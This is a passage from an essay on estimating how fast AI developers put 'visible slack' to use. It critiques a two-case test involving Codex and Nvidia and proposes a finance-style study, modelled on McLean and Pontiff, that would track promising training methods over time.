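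Christiano chose Codex and Nvidia as test cases before he knew the results, which is an advantage, but they aren't enough to estimate the rate at which developers use visible slack. Nvidia's markup wasn't slack, and the two remaining cases belong to the same boom in language models. Even if those two had been independent and randomly chosen, and developers had used both within five years, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would not rule out an industry that uses only 22 per cent of its visible slack in that time.

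McLean and Pontiff avoided much of this problem by following a full list of published stock predictors, whether or not traders had adopted them. A similar study of AI could list promising methods as they appeared, estimate what each would save, and check the whole list every year. This would be harder than in finance, because anyone can use old prices to calculate what an ignored stock predictor would have earned, whereas a training method that nobody has tried on a large model could be either slack or a method that doesn't work at that scale.
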